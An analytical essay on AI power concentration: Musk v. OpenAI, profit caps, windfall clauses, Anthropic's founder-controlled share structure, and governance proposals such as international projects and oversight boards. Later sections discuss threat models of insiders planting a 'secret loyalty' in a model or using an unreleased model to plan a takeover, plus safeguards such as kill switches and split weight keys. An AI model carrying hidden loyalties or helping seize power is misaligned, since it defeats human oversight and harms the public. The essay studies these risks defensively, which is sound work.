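OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. They also said that OpenAI needed far more capital than donors would provide to compete with Google DeepMind. The founders, including Musk, had discussed this problem in 2017. A small laboratory that kept every promise but could not afford to train leading models would have had little influence over who controls AGI.

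The need for capital explains why OpenAI sold shares in future profits. It is a weaker explanation for Brockman's personal stake, which he testified was worth about $30 billion, though a company competing for scarce researchers does have to offer shares. If the need for capital justifies one departure from the original plan, it can also justify another whenever competing becomes more expensive.

OpenAI's other defence is that the nonprofit is still in charge and has become one of the best-funded charities in history. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of a business valued at $852 billion. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and begun selling the Picassos. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the nonprofit still appoints the business's directors. It is fairer about openness, since the founders set out to develop technology for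 the public and OpenAI now sells access to it.

Altman told the jury that the founders had not wanted a single person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This was a good reason to refuse Musk's demands for control in 2017, and it applies to Altman as well. The conditions that Jennings and Bonta secured are among the few formal limits on him.

### Why the promises were hard to enforce

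OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, when the nonprofit was still firmly in charge, a judge might well have seen no breach. Musk waited until the change was obvious, and by then it was too late to sue. Some of his best evidence, Brockman's notes, came out only because the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand them over. Time limits protect people like OpenAI's investors and employees, who had relied on the new structure for years. But they work better for a single event, such as a theft, than for a gradual change of purpose. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of case, so Bonta or a successor might still be able to challenge the 2019 transfer of assets.

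The rules on who may sue also limited what Musk could ask for. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2025 that he could not bring claims on the nonprofit's behalf, and OpenAI argued that he therefore could not recover money for it either. It also argued that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek to remove a charity's director. OpenAI's employees, its users and the rest of humanity had no claim, and if OpenAI was right, a donor could ask for money for himself but not for the remedies that would have helped the charity most.

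Musk would have had a stronger case if the terms of his donations had been clearer. The donor in the UCLA case had agreed in advance that the money would go to another medical school if the university did not meet the conditions. Musk could have asked for something similar in 2015, such as a signed agreement that OpenAI would publish its code under a named licence or transfer its patents to another charity. The founders might have refused, because nobody knew then what would be safe to publish, but Musk would have learned of their refusal before giving them $38 million. The Charter is even vaguer, and a court would struggle to decide when power becomes "unduly" concentrated.

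Musk also founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, so he stood to benefit from damaging OpenAI whether or not the charity gained anything. His motives did not make his evidence false, and few people without a commercial interest could have paid for such a case. But if he had won his original demand, a nonprofit with a duty to humanity would have lost more than $100 billion to the owner of another leading AI developer, which would probably have concentrated power further.

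The attorneys general achieved more without a trial. They kept the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed in writing that the safety committee would stay within the nonprofit and keep its power to stop a release. They could do this because OpenAI needed them not to object to a large transaction it wanted to complete. OpenAI did not need their consent to stop publishing its research or to accept military contracts, and the 2025 agreements do not require it to ask.

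## Promises to give up profit: OpenAI's cap and the windfall clause

When OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019, it limited how much they could earn and promised the rest to its nonprofit. The same year, researchers at Oxford proposed that every AI company should commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate most of their shares. These promises could spread the income from AGI widely, but they reduce the concentration of power only if the people who receive the money also gain control over the company, and founders can arrange to give away the money while keeping control.

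### A cap of 100 times

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

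Very few investments return 100 times the original stake, so the cap cost investors little unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI was planning for that outcome and expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and to employees, whose stakes it also capped.

OpenAI added some protection against self-dealing. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. Investors agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment. But OpenAI wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", so it never promised to keep this structure.

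OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated them with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. In 2023, Microsoft's president described to its board a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, which is about seven times. A lower multiple can still allow a much larger payout, because later investors put in far more money.

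The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would make the 100-times cap rise. A cap that rose by 20% a year, for example, would reach about 250 times after five years. If a cap grows as fast as the investment, investors may never have to give anything up.

### What the nonprofit got instead

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on their value. Two attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company, and OpenAI promised it more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

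Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the caps together came to $300 billion, that investors and employees would have been paid first, and that the nonprofit never receives the additional shares:

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $75 billion |
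| $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $750 billion |

Compared with the cap, shares leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to take a large part of the world's income, the outcome the cap was meant for. The additional shares would narrow that gap by an unknown amount.

By 2025 the cap was also close to costing investors money. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when an early investor bought in, that investor's stake would reach the cap of 100 times the original investment at a valuation of about $300 billion, or somewhat higher because new shares dilute old ones. OpenAI's valuation has since passed $800 billion. Investors therefore had much more to gain from removing the cap in 2025 than in 2019.

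OpenAI had a reasonable argument for removing the cap. Investors who can buy uncapped shares in a competitor will want better terms to accept a cap, and OpenAI needed their money. The nonprofit also holds shares worth over $200 billion, at least on paper, whereas under the caps it might have waited many years for any surplus.

Even at its strictest, the cap limited only what investors could take out, so OpenAI could still have reinvested all its income in datacentres.

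### How a windfall clause would work

Under a windfall clause, a company commits to donating a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests rates that rise with profit, like those of an income tax. It measures profit as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary economic growth would not trigger large payments.

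Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
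| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Because every rate is below 100%, it would always gain by earning more. The 1% bracket would raise little money, but paying it would show that the company meant to keep its promise and test whether the clause worked before the sums became enormous.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly, for instance by retraining people who lose their jobs to AI or paying them for community work. They hope this would also make a political backlash less likely. They don't say who would distribute the money, but they want the distributors to be accountable and seen by the public as legitimate. The choice of distributor matters because whoever hands out half a trillion dollars a year also has considerable power.

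The proposed rates would do little to stop a company from dominating the economy. A company with annual profits equal to 10% of world output would pay about 18% of those profits and keep the rest, which is more than 8% of world output every year.

### Whether a company could bind itself

American directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts defer to directors' business judgement and have upheld corporate donations on the theory that charity benefits the company. Courts also judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually earned him over $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were reasonable pay in 2005 because nobody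 could count on such a rise.

A windfall clause could be similarly cheap when signed. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1.1 billion, but either figure is small for a large technology company. For comparison, the drug maker Gilead Sciences was the biggest corporate cash donor of 2015 and gave $447 million that year.

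This argument is much weaker for a leading developer now. If a company in 2026 gave itself a 20% chance of owing the same amount every year from 2035, the expected cost, discounted at 10%, would be about $455 billion. Its directors could not call that an ordinary donation. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic might have a different defence, because both companies are now public benefit corporations. But expected costs this large are why O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall.

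Even if a company is allowed to sign a windfall clause, it would have a duty to pay only under a binding contract with somebody who could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that designing the monitoring and enforcement would be a significant task. If a company only announced a clause on its website, a court might find no contract, as with Numenta's patent pledge. Several developers could solve this by exchanging promises, since each promise would be given in return for the others. However, they could then release each other, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause. A safer contract would include a charity as a party and require its consent to any change.

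### Taxes and disappearing profits

Some critics would rather tax windfall profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues think taxation might be better overall, and suggest that a clause could reduce a company's payments if these and its taxes together became an unreasonable burden. But individual companies can agree to a clause without the political majority that a new tax needs. A clause could also send money abroad, which most taxes do not. If an American company's AI put people in Kenya or the Philippines out of work, American taxes would probably do little for them. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that ordinary taxation might be insufficient if a few laboratories monopolised the profits, and treats the clause as a middle way.

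The objection that companies would avoid paying is harder to answer. A signatory could book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed, or pay them to staff as bonuses. O'Keefe and colleagues believe careful drafting would prevent some of this, but they concede that the clause probably cannot deal with a company that deliberately breaks its word. A company with a real windfall might also be able to obstruct the courts.

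A developer could even avoid the clause without cheating, by spending its income. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A company that spent all its revenue on computing could report no profit for years and owe nothing under the clause, while acquiring the resource that matters most for building AGI. A clause based on revenue or market value would be harder to avoid this way, but the company might not have the cash to pay what it owed.

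### A model of a race with a windfall clause

Companies might also refuse to sign because a promise to give away profits seems to help their competitors. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to argue that signing can be in a company's own interest. They extend a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which companies race to build transformative AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

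Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the companies' enmity towards each other. At *e* = 1, a company considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

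Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and everybody knows it. To overtake, the second company would have to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It would then expect *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lost. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

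Under a windfall clause, the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize. Let *w* measure how much companies dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*. The clause has the effect of multiplying enmity by

*(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)*.

If *w* is less than 1, this fraction is below 1 and enmity falls. The loser minds less about losing because part of the prize goes to causes it values, so the leader can afford to be more careful. With the same lead and enmity, and *w* = 0.2, the model gives these results:

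| Share of the prize donated | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Even the winner gains from donating 65%, because it keeps less of a prize that it is far more likely to enjoy. Bova and colleagues find that companies often have reason to join before anyone knows who is ahead, and that this incentive grows as the race becomes more dangerous. In their standard case, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, both would agree to donate the entire prize if *w* is at most about 0.4.

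The model also addresses the worry that signing gives non-signatories an advantage. The clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so no company has to give anything away while a rival keeps its profits. However, a single company, or a government with its own laboratory, could stop the clause from ever taking effect by refusing to sign.

The result also depends on companies donating much more than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. The company in their example would donate about 10% of its profit. In the table, donating that share raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%. A clause meant to slow a race would need far higher rates than one meant to pay for retraining, and companies would be less willing to sign it.

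Bova and colleagues also ask whether companies would try to leave once they knew who was winning. They find that the leader would often want to weaken a strong clause but would still prefer it to having no clause. However, a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe and still win would rather have no clause, because it gets nothing in return for its donation. Such a leader is also the most likely to end up with a monopoly. The model assumes that the winner pays, so it cannot show whether a company would honour the clause after winning.

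### How Anthropic's founders can give away their shares and keep control

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares. Zinner gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, when the company completed its stock market listing. At that price each holding was worth about $21 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% would donate about $17 billion and keep $4 billion.

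The founders' control comes from a different share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the listing, describes a single "Class F" share held by a company that the founders own. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, but no right to profits. The ordinary shares, including those sold to the public, divide the other 49.9%, no matter how many of them Anthropic issues.

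The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. After donating 80% of their shares, they would own about 2%, but their company would still cast 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

Their votes decide only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

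The trust may be a weaker check than one would expect from its four directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely and concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees hold a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

The filing justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). A good argument for protecting them from shareholders is that ordinary investors might have told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 rather than risk billions of dollars in sales. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote, so neither can use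 its stake to take Anthropic over. The same structure would also protect the founders if they abandoned Anthropic's limits on military use or began using its AI to gain power for themselves.

Anthropic has also promised to give away some of its own shares, committing 5% to a new fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If those increases compound, tenfold growth would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15%. This resembles the rising rates of a windfall clause, but the board doesn't have to make any of the additions. Anthropic owns the fund outright and decides who receives the money, although it has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations.

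Anthropic expects to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good through the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, according to its announcement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). At the company's current valuation, this would be one of the largest charitable commitments ever made. The founders' pledges could also improve their decisions, because someone who will give away 80% of any gain has less reason to take risks for a higher share price. But a founder who cared more about power than money could fulfill the pledge and still have a say over the controlling vote.

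## Whether one developer's refusal changes who holds power

A developer can give away its profits and still control its AI. If it refuses to serve an army, the army may buy the same thing elsewhere. This substitution changes the supplier but not the outcome. How much one company can achieve by refusing depends largely on how long the customer takes to replace it.

### How long a refusal delays the customer

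Suppose an AI company refuses to let a government use its model for mass surveillance, and a competitor is willing. Let *L* be the refuser's lead, meaning the time the competitor needs to match its current model. Let *S* be the time the customer needs to switch. The refusal then delays the customer by at most

*L + S*.

The delay reaches this maximum only if the customer waits for the competitor to catch up before starting to switch. If the customer starts switching immediately, the two periods overlap, and the delay is about as long as the longer period.

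Developers' leads over one another are currently short. In November 2026, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on an index of many benchmarks kept by the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of that index, although neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Anthropic was still first and OpenAI second on a different index, described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so on some tasks the lead was probably longer than a week.

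Even if every company that keeps its weights secret refused, the customer could still download an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models available on 3 December and looked up when a closed model had first reached their scores. A closed model had done so 93 days earlier for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

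The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that *S* is roughly 220 days. President Trump ordered the phase-out on 27 February 2026, and the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems.

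| Who refuses | Next supplier | *L* (days) | *L + S* (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI | 7 | 227 |
| Every developer of closed models | The maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 313 |
| The same, and the customer will not use a Chinese model | Amazon | 177 | 397 |

On these figures, one company's refusal holds up a determined customer for less than eight months, and nearly all of that is switching time.

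The Pentagon's actual loss was much smaller, because it kept using Claude while it moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved. The targeting system Maven had switched "months ago". The next switch should be even faster, since the department now runs models from several companies. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake with or without a dispute. Anthropic's refusal therefore helped push the department to use several suppliers, which will weaken the next refusal.

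The figures for open models are less certain. Raschka measured how long ago the best closed models performed as well as open models do now, whereas *L* is the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. The two are equal only if progress stays steady and companies keep releasing weights. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Raschka compared only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

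### What the formula leaves out

A customer can have a good model and still get little out of it. One official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. For users like this, help from a supplier's engineers may matter more than having a model that is a few weeks ahead on a benchmark.

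General scores also don't show differences in the abilities that matter most for power. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's overall figure. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). If no competitor had an equally good model for cyber operations, the agency lost more than general scores would suggest.

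A refusal can also change *L*. Several researchers left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. If enough of the best engineers moved from companies that accept such contracts to one that refuses them, the refuser's lead would grow. Its lead would shrink if it lost revenue it needed for chips by refusing.

The formula also leaves out what other people learn from a refusal. The scientists who boycotted missile-defence research in the 1980s wanted to sway Congress as well as withhold their labour, and Anthropic's dispute drew public attention to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". Such effects might last longer than a delay of a few months. But nobody has measured them, and the government's punishment of Anthropic may have deterred as many companies from refusing as Anthropic's example encouraged.

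### When refusing makes a difference

A refusal by a company far ahead of its competitors could delay a customer's access to advanced AI for as long as the company's lead lasted. If the company's AI was also speeding up its research, competitors might never catch up, and the delay could be permanent. But refusals would then work best when the company refusing is itself a serious threat to concentrate power.

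A government would also try hardest to override a company like that. It could use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that under this act a president could perhaps direct so much computing power to a state project that nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that its feasibility is contested, especially if Congress or the courts have not approved it.

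Several companies can keep a customer from getting the work done by refusing together, even if none of them is far ahead, but the customer needs only one to agree. Suppose four companies could do the work, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%. One company's decision determines whether the customer gets the work done only if the other three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%. If each company is as likely to accept as to refuse, that chance falls to 12.5%.

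In practice, the companies' decisions affect each other. A company may find it easier to refuse a contract after its competitors have refused, but the contract is also worth most when no other company will sign it. A formal agreement to refuse would reduce the temptation to sign. However, American antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing not to deal with a customer, so the companies might need permission from the government they were refusing.

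Refusal also has more force when the customer needs the developer's help after delivery. Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed, but it could decline to supply the next one. Open models now match the best closed models of three months ago, so if a customer received no upgrades, its adversaries would soon be able to download a model as good as its own. Google's contract reportedly obliges it to adjust safety settings when the government asks, which suggests that the Pentagon wants this help and does not want to depend on Google's goodwill to get it. A developer that promises such services in advance gives up much of its power to refuse later.

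### When refusing makes things worse

The replacement may be less careful. Suppose a careful developer's work for the customer would cause some expected amount of harm, and a competitor's would cause *k* times as much. If *q* is the chance that the competitor steps in, and no harm occurs if nobody does the work, then refusing reduces the expected harm only if

*q × k < 1*.

If the competitor is 50% more dangerous, *k* is 1.5, and refusing helps only if *q*, the chance of replacement, is below two-thirds. With several willing suppliers, *q* is close to 1, so refusing increases harm even if the replacement is only slightly more dangerous.

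This is a good argument for staying if the developer can go on being careful. Anthropic could have kept the Pentagon's business only by dropping its two limits, and it could not see or block what users did with a delivered model. It could still have influenced how reliable Claude was and which requests it declined, but only through training. Greater reliability might lead to fewer strikes on the wrong people, but it could also make a surveillance system worse for the citizens it watches.

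A successful refusal raises a different worry, because it gives a company a veto over an elected government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) thinks that extreme concentrations of power could be reduced if the company and the government each had significant power. He observes that competition weakens the company's power, since another firm "may fill the gap" when one declines to make a harmful but profitable product. Anyone who wants the leading developer to have real influence over how AGI is used therefore has a reason to prefer a single AGI company, or very few.

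Someone who fears companies more than governments should draw the opposite conclusion, because the competition that makes one developer's refusal ineffective also prevents any one company from becoming indispensable. If a developer's refusal were decisive, society could not easily ignore that developer.

### What each promise leaves open

Power could become concentrated because a company outgrows the institutions that check it, because a government stops needing the cooperation of its soldiers and officials, or because a small group takes over from inside. The promises that developers have made affect these dangers differently:

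| Promise | A company outgrows its checks | A government no longer needs its people | A small group takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up exclusive rights | Helps if the design is scarce; does little if chips and weights are | Does not stop an army from using the design | Lets outsiders study the design, but not a secretly trained model |
| Give up profit | Spreads income but can leave control with the founders | No direct effect | No direct effect |
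| Refuse military funding | No direct effect | Removes one supplier, which the government can usually replace | Keeps the developer's staff further from military systems |
| Restrict military use | No direct effect | Forbids the named uses while the contract lasts | Binds the customer, but not people inside the developer |

Of these pledges, promises about profits do the least to limit concentrated power, though a windfall clause might do a great deal of good with the money. Only the pledge to give up exclusive rights is aimed at a company's monopoly.

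None of these pledges restricts what a developer does with its own AI before releasing it. A chief executive who had given up patents, profits and weapons work could still use an unreleased model to plan a takeover, or ask a few engineers to train a secret loyalty into the next version. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers could misuse a model during internal deployment, and that catastrophic risks could arise even before training ends. A refusal cannot prevent this, because the person who would have to refuse is the one misusing the system, and staff could object only if they knew about the misuse.

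A promise about internal use would need different terms. The developer might agree to record everything its staff do with unreleased models, let outside auditors read the records, and require several people to approve any change to a model's training. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes related safeguards for a government project. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders and to separate audit and risk teams at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would also have a protected channel for dissent. A private company could adopt all of these safeguards, but its leaders would be funding their own oversight.

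### Shares that anyone can buy

Bostrom would spread ownership of AGI companies instead of relying on their restraint. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including governments of the host country's rivals. One country might be allowed to own up to 20%. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose special taxes.

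Bostrom expects this to protect the companies from seizure, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if it happened. Foreign governments that owned part of the leading project might also be slightly less desperate to overtake it. The model needs no new institution, and Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the existing industry already roughly resembled it, so it is much quicker to adopt than a treaty.

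He argues that it is also fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. A national project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal say in it. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The open model is therefore only slightly more equal, and few people would call its level of inequality fair.

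More seriously, shareholders may own a company without controlling it. Bostrom gives the example of a company with shares that carry one, ten or 1,000 votes, where the 1,000-vote shares are partly for founders. If the founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. He says that votes, like ownership, should ideally be spread widely, but founders who can raise money without giving up control have little reason to agree. Anthropic's founders kept just over half of the general vote when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

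The model also depends on the host government keeping its word once the company is enormously valuable, when the government would gain most by breaking it. Bostrom suggests putting datacentres in several countries and giving foreign governments a joint power to shut them down remotely. For example, the machines might stop unless enough governments kept sending coded messages. A government that planned to seize the company would presumably look for a way around this safeguard before acting.

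### An international project

Several governments could instead build AGI together and forbid anyone else in their countries from doing so. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, bases its design for such a project on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not pass one alone.

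The design adds physical and technical safeguards to voting. Half the datacentres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the datacentres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine. These measures address the danger of one government taking the system for itself far more directly than any developer's promise does.

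But the project would deliberately create a monopoly. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's main disadvantages compared with well-regulated private companies. The note's case for accepting this risk is that a monopoly could slow down for safety, whereas a company with close competitors might not be able to. If the voting rules or switches failed, no rival developer would be left to check whoever took over.

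It is also unclear why the United States would join an international project. Forethought cites shared costs, foreign talent and secure chip supplies as possible reasons, and suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. It concedes that many such threats are unlikely now, but expects countries to behave very differently if they come to believe AGI is near. Bostrom adds that an international project would not by itself stop others from pursuing their own. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by building their own satellite network.

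### A board inside a government project

If the United States took over AGI development by itself, the main check would have to come from within. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the project, which would need the board's approval to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would prepare for crises, including an attempt to seize power from inside the project.

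She argues only that a centralised government AGI project without such safeguards might do more damage than private development, not that the government should centralise AGI. A board with legal authority is much stronger than a company's internal committee, because the project's managers could not abolish the board by rewriting a policy.

However, a board of AI specialists may be the wrong body to prevent an abuse of power. Specialists could judge whether a model was likely to escape human control, but they would have no special ability to decide whether a president was entitled to use a perfectly obedient model against protesters. Civilian members with experience of courts or elections would be better able to decide that, although a president who chose the members could still pick loyal ones.

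Secrecy would make the problem worse, because few outsiders would find out if a secret AGI project ignored its board. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

### Limits that bind every supplier

A law against particular government uses of AI avoids the problem of substitution because it binds the government whichever company supplies the model. The complaint that a private company is overruling elected officials would also no longer apply, since elected legislators would have set the limit. Congress would not have to rewrite the Pentagon's contracts, because a contract for "all lawful uses" excludes a use as soon as Congress makes it unlawful.

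Neither of Anthropic's two limits is known to have become American law. The Pentagon has a directive on human judgment over the use of force, but a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in one area by restricting police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the armies and intelligence agencies that the developers' promises are about.

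Legislation is slow as well. Bostrom thinks that if AI advanced very quickly, officials and executives would have to make many decisions before anyone could write rules for those decisions. But a ban on using AI to watch the whole population would make as much sense for a weak model as for a powerful one, so Congress could pass it in advance.

Enforcement is the harder problem because the executive branch would have to police itself. Congress could let people sue the government for watching them illegally, but they would first have to find out that they had been watched.
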